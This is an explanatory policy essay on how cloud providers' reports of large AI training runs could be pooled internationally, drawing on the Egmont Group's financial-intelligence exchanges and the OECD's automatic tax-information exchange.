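# Pooling cloud providers' training-run reports in an international AI agency

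## What cloud providers would report, and why some want the reports pooled

Companies that build large artificial intelligence models need a great deal of processing power, or compute, and many of them rent it. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud own data centres with specialised AI chips, which they rent out by the hour. A provider knows who rents its chips and for how long, so several researchers, and at one point the US government, have proposed that providers report their largest customers to the state. Each training-run report would record who used a large amount of compute, how much they used, when and where. Some of the same researchers also want governments to pool the reports. Pooling means any arrangement that lets authorities compare reports from different countries, whether or not one database holds them all. No such arrangement exists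 yet.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. The software passes a batch of data through the model, measures the error, calculates how much each parameter contributed to it, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this with the next batch for weeks or months. A single chip would take too long, so the developer spreads the work over thousands or tens of thousands of chips, which exchange results over very fast links. The whole computation is called a training run, and its size is usually measured by the total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. When a developer rents the chips, the cloud provider manages the building, power and hardware, while the developer controls the code and data.

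### What a provider can see

Under that division of labour, the provider still knows a fair amount even if it never looks at the customer's files. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that every provider has at least its billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, which it collects anyway to send invoices and keep the machines running. The order itself is also informative. Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a customer generally has to specify the type of cluster and how the chips should connect, and that these choices tend to differ with the purpose. Someone who wants ten thousand chips on one tightly linked network is probably planning to train a model. Network traffic gives another hint, since chips in a training run exchange data mostly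 with one another, while a finished model that serves the public constantly receives requests and sends answers over the internet.

How much such hints reveal is less settled. In 2023 Egan and Heim thought it was not always clear what a customer was doing, because training a model and running a finished one at scale both take a lot of compute, and a provider can't easily verify what the customer says about it. A year later Heim and colleagues judged that providers could likely detect large-scale training from data they already hold, though they listed making detection robust against deliberate evasion as an unsolved problem. They also said that without access to code and data, a provider cannot establish what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

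The quantity of compute is easier to establish, because providers bill by the chip-hour. The conversion is a multiplication:

FLOP = number of chips × hours × 3,600 × useful operations per chip per second

A chip that performs 4×10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second performs 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours.

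The last term in the formula is the least certain. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second might do useful work at 40% of that rate, which gives a figure like 4×10^14. The invoice shows the full hour whatever the percentage. If the true share is between 30% and 50%, those 7 million chip-hours amount to between 7.5×10^24 and 1.25×10^25 FLOP. Egan and Heim describe the total as easy for a provider to identify, which seems right for a ceiling or a rough estimate. But it is not precise enough to settle a dispute with a customer whose training run is close to a legal threshold.

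A customer who bought 7 million chip-hours may have trained one large model or a dozen small ones, and the total alone doesn't show which. Heim and colleagues suggest requiring the customer to say, and having the provider check the answer against actual usage and flag any mismatch.

### What a report would hold

A report is of little use if the provider does not know who its customer really is. Egan and Heim propose requiring providers to run know-your-customer checks, as banks have long had to, on customers who use compute above a set threshold. These checks establish who a customer is and who owns it. The list of information to collect is long but ordinary, and Egan and Heim expect most customers to have the documents ready because their banks already ask for them.

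The most detailed official version is American. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have made US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The two lists overlap a good deal:

| | Record proposed by Egan and Heim | Report proposed by the Department of Commerce |
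|---|---|---|
| Customer | Company name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, directors and board members, tax number or equivalent | Business name and any other names in use, address, country of incorporation, email, telephone |
| Owners | Full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address, government identity number | Names of the beneficial owners, including the ultimate one |
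| Money | Source of funding, where unclear | Card, account, transaction or digital wallet numbers |
| Amount | Total operations, worked out from chip-hours | Estimated operations in the run, model of the main AI chip |
| Time | Changes in contract and in pattern of use | Expected start and completion dates |
| Place | Internet addresses and large data flows that involve a country of concern | Internet addresses with the time of each access, place from which the training request comes |
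| Purpose and security | Stated purpose, details of anyone to whom the customer sublets the compute | Protection of the trained model, serious security incidents in the past four years |

Most of the information in the left-hand column would stay with the provider. Egan and Heim would have providers report to the government only those customers who match a "high-risk" profile, for instance because they appear on a sanctions list, cannot explain their funding, or ask for far more compute than today's leading models needed. Heim and colleagues similarly distinguish keeping records from reporting them. They think providers should often hold the information until they receive a legal demand for it, but that regulators may want large training runs reported without having to ask. The distinction matters for pooling because an authority can share only what it has received.

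The Commerce list also has a gap for anyone comparing reports from several countries, because it covers where the training request came from but not which data centre the chips are in. Neither list includes a code that is sure to identify the same company everywhere, since a tax number normally identifies a company only in the country that issued it.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The reporting laws now in force apply to companies that develop models, not to those that rent out chips. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a potential source of systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", but this doesn't mean a cloud provider.) California's SB 53, in effect since January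 2026, applies to developers that train with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires them to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents to the state, and places further duties on those with large revenues.

Both laws depend on the developer counting honestly. Heim and colleagues argue that self-reporting may become less reliable as developers gain more reason to obscure their results. A report from the cloud provider would give the regulator a second figure from a company with different incentives. However, it would not cover developers that own their data centres unless the reporting duty also applied to internal use.

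The United States came close to creating such a duty. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and told the Department of Commerce to make cloud providers report large runs by foreign customers. Commerce proposed the resulting rule in January 2024. Providers would have had to report within 15 days of a covered transaction, or of learning about one. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have reported to their US supplier, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. "Transaction" had a broad meaning. One of the rule's examples was an American company that invests in a foreign one by giving it cloud credits, with reason to believe the credits will pay for a large training run. The Department left the exact technical threshold to later guidance. The rule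 did not cover customers whose owners were all American, so even a complete set of reports would have shown only part of what was happening on American chips.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended the instruction behind the reporting duty. The identity checks were based on a separate order of January 2021, which the revocation did not affect, but they have not become law either. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) lists nothing after the public consultation closed on 29 April 2024.

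American policy has since relied on export controls instead. Until recently, these did not stop data centres abroad from renting advanced American chips to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy them. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to an official opinion of 2009, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed in 2014. BIS narrowed the position sharply on 19 November 2026. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

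The new rule sets its threshold at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measures speed rather than total work. It is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold comes to roughly 750 chips of the kind in the example above. A customer with that many would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule catches much smaller users than the European presumption does, but only those headquartered in certain countries. The rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", facilities that share work over a network as though they were one, so a developer can't stay under the limit just by spreading its rented chips over several of them.

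Data centres must now carry out due diligence on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. This is much of the work that a know-your-customer check would involve, but the findings are used for a licensing decision and not for a report about training. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains that companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement if monthly reports are filed, but those reports are tied to chip shipments. None of the laws described here obliges a cloud provider to tell a government that a customer is training a large model.

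### The argument for pooling

Suppose a country did require cloud providers to report training runs above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a developer wanted to carry out a run of 1.5×10^26 FLOP unnoticed. It could rent a third of the compute from each of three providers. Each provider would see 5×10^25 FLOP, half the threshold, and would have no reason to think the work was part of a larger run.

When US law required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began to break large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expect developers with something to hide to do the same with compute. They would like providers to share information to catch it, but warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Heim and colleagues want regulators to standardise and aggregate the reports from different providers, also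 to catch structuring.

A national authority could do that for the providers that report to it, but not for a run divided among providers in three countries, because each authority would see only one piece. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, made this case at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) records that he called for an international reporting regime covering both developers and compute providers. He argued that it would help expose attempts to escape domestic regulation, particularly by spreading a training run over several providers and across national borders.

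The argument is sound only if two things are true. First, developers must be able to divide a large run between distant sites at a tolerable cost. But *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Trager also co-wrote, said in the same year that training large AI systems required chips in one physical location, given the technology of the time. Second, the reporting threshold must be low enough for each part of a split run to trigger a report. In the example of the three providers, the threshold is too high, so the authorities would have no reports to pool.

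Trager conceded two difficulties, one of which is the confidentiality of the providers' customers. The suggested answer was to report only metadata where possible (facts about the computation, not its contents), to use techniques that protect privacy, and to borrow from the technical and legal methods providers already use to detect crimes such as unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. This would keep code and training data out of the reports, but it would protect commercial secrets less well, since a competitor may want to know the size and dates of a training run.

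The other difficulty is national security, for which Trager thought the regime might need certain exceptions. Governments seem unlikely to agree to a regime without such exceptions. But if each state could apply them at its own discretion, it could withhold the runs that other states most want to see, so it would matter a good deal who decides what qualifies.

A pool could take four main forms. With exchange on request, an authority that has doubts about a customer asks its counterparts abroad what records they hold on it. With automatic exchange, authorities send one another their reports on a fixed schedule. With a central register, they would place the reports with an international agency. With advance notice, states would announce large training runs before they begin. The designs differ in whether someone must suspect a customer before records are compared, how authorities would recognise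 the same customer in several countries' reports, who could be trusted with the secrets, and whether the law would let the reports leave the country.

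## Exchange on request, as financial intelligence units do it

The least ambitious of the four designs, exchange on request, leaves each training-run report with the national authority that received it. Financial intelligence units, the national offices to which banks must report transactions that look criminal, have worked this way for three decades. The Egmont Group, a network through which they exchange information, has 182 member units.

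The Egmont Group began on 9 June 1995 as an informal forum of about a dozen units and had no charter until 2007. Under the current charter, revised in November 2025 (Egmont Group 2025), the members are the units, not their governments. The heads of the units write and amend the charter by consensus, so it is closer to a club's rules than to a treaty. It binds members in the sense that the group can discipline a unit that breaks it. The group has no common database. Units exchange requests and replies over the Egmont Secure Web, which the members jointly own. A secretariat runs this network from day to day, organises meetings, keeps the accounts and supports members, but none of its listed tasks involves holding members' reports.

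### One exchange, step by step

The rules for an exchange are in the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units*, which the heads of the units approved in July 2025. Suppose a bank in country A reports a company whose money came from an account in country B, and A's unit wants to know who controls that account.

When A's unit writes to B's unit, it should describe the case, explain the likely link with B, give its reason for asking and, as far as it can, say how it will use the answer. The request should be specific and no broader than the case needs. A's unit must justify any request for records covering an unusually long period, and it must give B's unit enough information to determine whether it can lawfully reply.

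If A suspects that countries C and D are also involved, it can write to all three at once, provided it explains what connects these countries. It should not send a request to a long list of units unless it can justify the link to each one.

B's unit acknowledges the request and starts looking. It can search beyond its own files, because units should be able to make domestic inquiries for a foreign unit and share whatever they could have obtained for a case of their own. That can include going back to a bank for more information. The Principles encourage B to send at least an interim, partial or negative reply within 30 business days, but they set no deadline for the full answer. A can mark a request as urgent if it explains why, and B should then do its best to meet A's timetable.

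B can also refuse if A cannot protect the information effectively, does not reciprocate, or has repeatedly cooperated badly. B must justify any refusal. It cannot refuse merely because of bank secrecy, because the request also involves tax, or because A's unit belongs to the police while B's is an office in a ministry. An investigation under way in B is a valid reason only if answering would impede it.

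A may use the answer only for the purpose for which B gave it, and needs B's authorisation before passing it to anyone else or using it in court. But B should give consent promptly and as widely as possible, and A may assume that it can share the answer with the authorities named in its request unless B explicitly says no. B can withhold consent if, for example, disclosure could damage a criminal investigation or would be clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person or of B's own state. A must protect the information at least as well as it protects similar domestic material.

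### How much the units exchange

The Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* gives totals for 2024:

| | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Reports of transactions above a fixed amount | 852,208,870 |
| Reports of cash transactions above a fixed amount | 305,117,753 |
| Reports of suspicious transactions | 22,601,956 |
| Spontaneous disclosures sent abroad | 106,736 |
| Requests sent to other member units | 22,625 |

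A spontaneous disclosure is information that a unit sends abroad without being asked. Only 139 members answered the survey, so the true totals are probably higher.

The units sent one request for every thousand suspicious-transaction reports they received, which gives an idea of how selective the system is. Nearly everything that banks report stays in the country where they reported it. The ratio is not the share of reports that cross a border, because a single request can concern more than 50 people or companies, and many reports presumably have no foreign element.

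The units also differ in type and powers. Of the 139 that answered, 102 are administrative offices, 18 belong to law enforcement, two are judicial and 17 are hybrids. Ninety-seven can suspend or postpone a transaction, and 22 carry out criminal investigations or prosecutions. The charter lists these differences, along with legal restrictions, among the obstacles to cooperation. The authorities that receive training-run reports would probably be just as varied, since one country might give the job to a trade ministry and another to a security agency or an AI regulator. Egmont's experience suggests that such bodies can work together despite their differences.

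### The same procedure for training runs

Suppose the developer from the earlier example splits its run equally among three providers in countries A, B and C, so that none of them has to report it. An engineer who has left the company then tells A's authority that the run also used data centres in B and C. The authority asks its two counterparts for records on the company, its owners and its subsidiaries over the relevant months. They ask their cloud providers, which still have the invoices. Each reply shows about 35 million chip-hours, and A's authority can add up the parts to get the run's total.

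This is the best argument for exchange on request. Neither automatic exchange nor a central register would have revealed the run, because both circulate reports that authorities already hold, and in this case there were no reports. A request can also cover providers' underlying records, but only if national law requires providers to keep records on customers below the threshold and allows an authority to demand them for a foreign counterpart. Heim and colleagues' proposal that providers hold information until they receive a legal demand for it would meet the first condition but not the second.

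Exchange on request also leaves less to steal, because nobody assembles a list of the world's largest training runs. When an authority answers a request, it discloses what it knows about one customer to one counterpart, for one purpose. National offices do get hacked. In June 2026, Panama's financial intelligence unit took all its platforms offline after a security breach, and Newsroom Panama's *A Hacker Displayed Documents Obtained in an Alleged Cyberattack* (2026) reported that the attackers claimed to have leaked more than 87,000 records. A similar attack on a compute authority would expose that country's reports and whatever other authorities had sent it, but not the records of every participating country. An authority that knew a counterpart had weak security could also refuse to send anything until the counterpart fixed it.

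Governments with secrets of their own might also find exchange on request easier to accept. Egmont's grounds for refusing a request don't include national security, but states would surely insist on adding it for compute. Trager's worry that states will want exceptions applies to every design. But an authority that receives a refusal knows its information is incomplete, whereas nobody may notice that a report is missing from a shared register.

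Three or four authorities could start exchanging information on request once they had signed a memorandum of understanding and agreed on a form for requests, without waiting for a treaty or an agency. Egmont grew from a dozen founders to 182 members in this way, but it took thirty years and international standards that required countries to have a financial intelligence unit. No such standard requires countries to have an authority that receives training-run reports.

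Speed is a bigger problem. The formula in the previous section gives about 145 days for the divided run if the developer rents 10,000 chips in each country, so a reply after six weeks would arrive during training. With 30,000 chips in each country, the run would take 48 days. A request sent on the first day might then get no reply until the last week, and B might reply only that it was still looking. A compute version would need a shorter deadline or heavy use of the urgent procedure, unless its purpose was only to establish afterwards who had trained what.

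### Getting in and getting cut off

An authority that sends a customer's secrets abroad has to trust the recipient. Egmont tries to secure that trust partly through its admission rules. A candidate must be a genuine financial intelligence unit, be fully operational, and be willing and legally able to exchange information with all the other members. The heads of the existing units decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an admission unless the chair rules that the group has dealt with the objection.

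Members must also be independent of their governments in their daily work. A unit may sit inside a ministry, but it needs its own servers and premises, and it must decide for itself which requests to answer. In November 2025 the group added 18 detailed requirements on independence and gave existing members three years to meet them. This condition might be the hardest for a compute authority to meet. In the United States, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security has the most experience of tracking advanced chips, but it exists to carry out the government's export policy.

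The Egmont Group's *Support and Compliance Process* (2026) sets out how the group deals with members that break its rules. Four things can start the process: a formal complaint by another unit, a significant change in a unit's powers or organisation, poor marks in an international evaluation of its country, or failure to meet routine duties such as paying fees. In most cases the group then looks up the rule in a table that rates the risk of breaking it. The rules on answering requests promptly, using information only for the agreed purpose and keeping it secure are all rated "high". Lesser breaches lead to training and advice. Serious ones lead to an action plan, and if that fails, the heads of the units can choose from sanctions ranging from a warning, through a ban from meetings and loss of access to the secure network, to suspension and removal. In an emergency, the chair can cut off a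 unit's access to the network at once and seek the heads' confirmation afterwards.

Colombia lost access to the Egmont Group's secure network after its president at the time, Gustavo Petro, made public confidential documents about the purchase of Pegasus, a spyware program. The documents came from financial intelligence that Israel had sent, according to Semana's *Colombia recuperó el acceso al intercambio de datos del Grupo Egmont* (2026). On 23 September 2024, the group's chair, Elżbieta Franków-Jaśkiewicz, announced that the heads of the financial intelligence units had confirmed the suspension (*Statement by the Chair of the Egmont Group on FIU Colombia*, 2024). Colombia stayed a member but could not use the network to send or receive financial intelligence until October 2026, when it regained access after completing an action plan on data protection and confidentiality.

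Losing access for two years is a real penalty for a country with a large drug trade, and it gives other governments a reason to be careful. But it came too late to keep the documents secret, and it punished the unit for something the president had done. An authority that stores foreign training-run reports securely may still be unable to stop its own head of state from reading one out on television.

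After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the group first reduced the rights of Russia's unit, Rosfinmonitoring. *Egmont Group Chair's Statement in Response to the Russian Federation's Actions*, by the then chair Xolisile Khanyile, listed measures that included limiting the unit to virtual attendance at meetings. In October 2023 the heads of the units suspended its membership, for reasons unrelated to a leak. Franków-Jaśkiewicz (2023) explained that Rosfinmonitoring's position on its government's actions had severely eroded trust. The US Treasury's *Statement from Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence Brian Nelson* (2023) welcomed the decision and added that the Russian government was organising the evasion of sanctions and export controls. Rosfinmonitoring replied, in a statement carried by the Russian news agency TASS, that the suspension was purely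 political and violated the charter.

Whoever is right about the charter, the episode is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the model. A group that relies on trust works best among countries with the least reason to check on one another, and it may lose a member just when the others most want to know what is happening there. Egmont did keep Russia's unit as a member for about twenty months after the invasion. Rival states might likewise keep a compute-reporting group together while relations were merely bad, but it seems unwise to count on that in a crisis.

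Governments could also misuse requests. The chair of the Egmont Group has issued a statement on allegations that some financial intelligence units used their powers to restrict or coerce civil society groups critical of their governments, and condemned such abuse. Similarly, a government that wanted to help its own AI companies could invent a doubt about a foreign competitor and ask how much compute it had rented. The duty to give reasons makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, since a government can easily write them.

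### Having to suspect first

In the example above, A's authority learned of the split run from a former employee. Without that tip, it would have had no reason to write to B and C, because its provider's customer had valid papers and an ordinary source of funds. Under this design, nobody compares the three contracts until someone suspects a problem.

This is less of a problem in finance because banks look for odd behaviour from the start and report it, which produces the 22.6 million suspicious-transaction reports. A training-run report need not involve any suspicion. It is more like the table's 852 million reports that banks file because a transaction exceeds a fixed amount. Egan and Heim's proposal to report only "high-risk" customers would bring compute closer to the suspicious-transaction model, but a well-funded developer that keeps each contract to a modest size would not fit the high-risk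 profile.

An authority might also get a clue from a developer releasing a model that looks too capable for the compute the developer was known to have rented, or from a provider noticing unusually heavy traffic between its chips and a data centre abroad. The traffic would be particularly useful because the authority would then know which country to ask. Only one of the three authorities needs to notice something. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 27%. The true figure is probably lower, because all three providers would see the same well-prepared papers, and papers that fooled one would tend to fool the others.

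An authority also could not simply ask every country. Egmont's rule against mass mailing protects units from floods of speculative requests and customers from having their names sent around the world on a hunch. An authority that suspected a split run but did not know where the other parts were could not show a link to the countries it asked. A compute version could relax the rule, and there is some reason to, because relatively few countries host clusters of tens of thousands of advanced chips. A request to all of them would go to far fewer recipients than one to Egmont's 182 members. But each request would tell every recipient which company was under suspicion, and an authority that sent one for every large customer would in effect be running a register through individual requests.

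### Whether authorities would volunteer what they know

Defenders of the Egmont model could reply that units do not have to wait for a request. In 2024 they volunteered information almost five times as often as they asked for it. If B's authority noticed that a company based in A was renting a great deal of compute, it could tell A without being asked.

The total of 106,736 disclosures cannot show whether this is enough, because nobody knows how many the units should have made. The European Union offers a better test. Since June 2017, its anti-money-laundering law has required each member state's unit to forward promptly any report that "concerns another Member State". A 2016 study of the units stressed that this duty was automatic. A unit had to apply it based on objective facts alone, without first deciding whether the case was important or the suspicion well founded.

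Two years after the duty took effect, the European Commission's *Assessing the framework for cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units* (2019) examined how the units were carrying it out. In all but one member state, the volume of reports forwarded had not risen substantially. The units did little better at a related duty, to pass on other information relevant to another state. In 2018, 16 member states sent fewer than 100 such items each, and six did not use the network's function for sending them at all. The Commission concluded that few member states complied with their legal obligation to forward or disseminate cross-border reports.

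The same units did much better when another unit asked them for information. All of them generally seemed to answer requests, and the vast majority did so within the month that Egmont recommended. Five reported an average of a week or less. The Commission still thought this slow, because police and judicial authorities in the Union usually exchange information within a few days. A request gives a unit a particular task, and the unit that made it will notice if it goes unanswered, whereas a country that should have been forwarded a report will probably never know if it wasn't.

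Conditions were also favourable, because the member states shared a legal system, a court that can enforce it and a dedicated network, FIU.net, and forwarding was compulsory. Egmont's worldwide rules on forwarding are weaker. They include a general duty to exchange information both spontaneously and on request, but the specific principle on disclosures only encourages units to make them, and the compliance table rates that principle "medium".

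This evidence is seven years old and rests largely on the units' own answers to questionnaires, but the problem may persist. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which presents the findings of a summit held by the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC) in October 2026, still lists as one obstacle that units receive reports they cannot match across borders. This reflects the impressions of about 170 participants, not a measurement.

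How far the finding carries over to compute depends on why the European units failed. The Commission blamed in particular the repeated breakdowns of FIU.net, which made sharing cumbersome, and the units' very different ideas of what made a report "relevant" to another country. Breakdowns would matter less for compute, because an authority with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would receive few enough reports for one official to read them all, whereas a large country's financial intelligence unit has to sort through a mass of bank reports. Authorities could avoid disagreements over relevance with a mechanical rule, such as forwarding every report whose customer has its registered office, parent company or ultimate owner in another participating country. The report that the US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024 includes all of these details, or something close to them.

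With such a rule, B and C would forward their reports on the developer to A, its home country, and A could add them up without first having to suspect anything. A would still miss contracts below the threshold and any that the developer had signed through a company with no visible connection to it. Otherwise the rule would work, because it would leave nothing to the sender's judgement. The authorities would then have replaced exchange on request with something close to the automatic exchange that tax authorities practise.

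Egmont is trying to ease the same problem without going that far. Its annual report describes a matching system for the Egmont Secure Web, still in development, that should make exchanges between units more efficient. European units already have a hit/no-hit tool in FIU.net, which shows a unit only whether another unit holds a matching record. If compute authorities had a similar tool, A could check all its large customers against the records in B and C without first suspecting any of them, and send a request only where it got a hit. But the search would find only what the other authorities had on file, so they would need to collect at least the names of customers below the reporting threshold.

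## Automatic exchange, as tax authorities do it

Tax authorities once relied on requests too. A Danish official who thought a resident had money in Switzerland could ask the Swiss authorities about it, but needed grounds for suspicion first, and a well-hidden account rarely provides any. In 2013 the G20 group of large economies endorsed automatic exchange instead, and a year later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the rules as the Common Reporting Standard. Countries that apply the standard send one another records of bank accounts every year, whether or not anyone suspects the account holders.

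If training-run reports were exchanged automatically, no authority would have to suspect a developer first or decide which reports might interest another country, which the EU's financial intelligence units often failed to do. Because each file would be due on a fixed date, the recipient would notice if it didn't arrive.

### One record's route

Suppose a Danish resident has an account at a Swiss bank. The bank must establish where its customer is resident for tax. After the end of the year, it records the account's owner, its balance, and any interest, dividends and sale proceeds. It sends this record to the Swiss tax office in a fixed file format, which a note by the Government of Jersey describes as part of the standard. The Swiss office passes the record to Denmark by September, and the Danish office matches it to a taxpayer and can compare it with the tax return.

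*Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an account belongs to a company, the record always goes to the company's country of residence. If the company is "passive", meaning it mainly holds investments, the record also goes to the countries where its owners live. If it is "active", meaning it mainly does ordinary business, the bank does not have to look for the owners.

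The legal basis is a single multilateral agreement, which saves each country from negotiating a hundred treaties. After a country signs, it passes a national law, its banks start to collect the information when that law takes effect, and the first exchange follows (Casi, Spengel and Stage, *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, 2020). Each pair of signatories must also activate its own exchange relationship before they can exchange records, and the OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information* page lists the pairs that have done so. The network therefore grows gradually. Andorra sent data to 39 partners in 2018 and 77 in 2025, while Armenia began in 2025 with 21, according to the OECD's *Exchanges of information under the AEOI Standard* (2026).

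The records travel through the Common Transmission System, which the OECD created for the purpose. *The OECD's Common Transmission System*, a post by the tax-reporting firm TransWorld Compliance, compares it to a traffic policeman. A tax office packages its data and sends it to the system, which checks the security protocols and passes the data to the right country. The system doesn't build up a common database, so nobody can search the world's accounts from one place, though the OECD does keep overall totals.

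### What the exchanges achieved

The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) reports that authorities exchanged information on more than 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion in 2024. By then, 116 jurisdictions had begun to take part. The total value is probably too high, because an account with several owners generates a record for each owner. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025) collected figures from 16 countries for *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* and found that only three had corrected for this.

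Economists have studied bank deposits to see whether the exchanges changed anyone's behaviour, which volume alone doesn't show. Casi and colleagues used quarterly figures from late 2014 to late 2017 to compare foreign deposits in tax havens with those in other countries, before and after each country passed its law. Deposits in havens fell by 11.9%, or about $46 billion, relative to the others. However, deposits in the United States, which had not joined, rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, relative to other non-havens once the standard took effect. Casi and colleagues lowered the two sums to $45 billion and $55 billion in the journal version.

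These totals mix households with companies that had no reason to hide money. *Automatic for the (tax) people* (Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2024) used restricted data that separated the two and found that households accounted for most of the decline. Household deposits in the havens studied fell by 28.5%, or about $70 billion, according to *Tackling tax evasion*, the summary published by the journal Economic Policy. Here too, some of the money went to havens outside the system.

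The OECD paper *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres* links automatic exchange to a 22% fall in foreign deposits in financial centres, and the older method, exchange on request, to a fall of around 10% in its early years. The comparison is rough because the agreements on requests covered fewer pairs of countries, but the size of the gap suggests that automatic exchange has some additional effect.

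The best evidence comes from Denmark, where Boas, Johannesen and colleagues matched about 650,000 foreign records a year to people's tax returns, wealth and bank transfers. They estimate that automatic exchange cut the offshore tax gap by about 70% from what it would otherwise have been. Account holders brought home about 40% of the wealth that would have stayed hidden and declared another 20%. The tax office could recover only about 10% through audits based on the new records. So the standard worked mainly because people expected their government to receive a report, and less because of audits. A developer that expected its home authority to see its foreign contracts might likewise declare a large run itself, but only if failing to do so carried a penalty.

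The same study also checked whether banks were sending the required records. The researchers looked at Danes who had moved money to or from their own accounts abroad, for whom the foreign bank should have filed a record. In close to 30% of cases, Denmark had received nothing. This may be partly because the authority supervising the bank gains little from strict checks, since the lost tax belongs to another country. A government that wants to attract data centres might be just as lax about reports on foreign customers. The recipient could at least run a test like the Danish one by comparing the reports with a developer's payments to cloud providers abroad.

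Two loopholes in the tax system have close parallels in compute. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello 2026) describes leaked data from a large bank on the Isle of Man. For 81% of the wealth of customers from participating countries, the duty to report lay with other firms, such as funds and trust companies, and in some cases the customers controlled those firms. The duty to report training runs could similarly fall to cloud resellers, so it should stay with whoever runs the chips. Money also moved into assets that the standard does not cover. About 9% of what left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property. A developer could similarly avoid cloud providers' reports by building its own data centre, though that takes far more time and money than buying property.

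The American exception would also matter more in compute than in banking. The United States does receive records on its own taxpayers from foreign banks, under a separate law that was the model for the standard. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American, and a reporting system without them would miss much of what it was meant to cover.

### Security checks, and the Bulgarian breach

Under automatic exchange, an authority sends thousands or millions of records to a counterpart before it knows what the counterpart will do with them, so it needs some assurance in advance. The Global Forum, a body of more than 170 jurisdictions that oversees the standard, assesses each country's data security before the country may receive anything. A country that falls short must first carry out an action plan. The Forum assesses each country again once its exchanges are running.

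Bulgaria had passed the first check when hackers broke into its National Revenue Agency and gave a large amount of data to the media on 15 July 2019. Tax Notes reported that the breach affected about 4 million living Bulgarians and 1.1 million who had died. The OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) confirmed that the stolen data included records that other countries had sent under the standard.

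The Global Forum suspended exchanges as soon as it learned of the breach and sent a team of security experts. Other countries did not have to send Bulgaria anything until it had fixed the problems and passed a review. International Adviser's *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria* reported that the Swiss would withhold the 2018 account data due that September. In December, Bulgaria announced that it would temporarily send but not receive the reports in which multinational companies break down their business by country (Diacron Group's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020)).

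The OECD stressed that the hackers had not touched the transmission system, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya is not reassured. *Security concerns relating to CRS data transmission* (2025), its letter to the OECD, cites the firm's own research and complaints about the system's risks.

For compute, how the records were distributed may matter more than the suspension, which could protect only future data. Bulgaria held foreign records only about people and companies connected with Bulgaria, so the thieves learned nothing about a Frenchman's account in Singapore. If countries sent training-run reports only to a developer's home country, a breach would expose almost nothing in a country with no AI developers, but in a country with several it would expose all their foreign contracts at once. Competitors could still read those contracts long after the Global Forum's equivalent had cut the country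 off.

### Adding a new kind of provider

The original standard left out crypto-assets, so the OECD later wrote a separate Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. Trading platforms and digital wallet providers must report their users' identities, balances and transactions to the local tax office, which will send the records to each user's country of residence. As of December 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to this, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025), with the first exchanges due in 2027.

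Countries still choose their partners. On 25 November 2026 the Swiss government approved a list of 57 partner jurisdictions for exchanging crypto tax data, including the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union (Faridi, 2026, *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting*). Switzerland will send data from 2028, and only to jurisdictions on the list that formally express interest and fully meet the OECD's standards.

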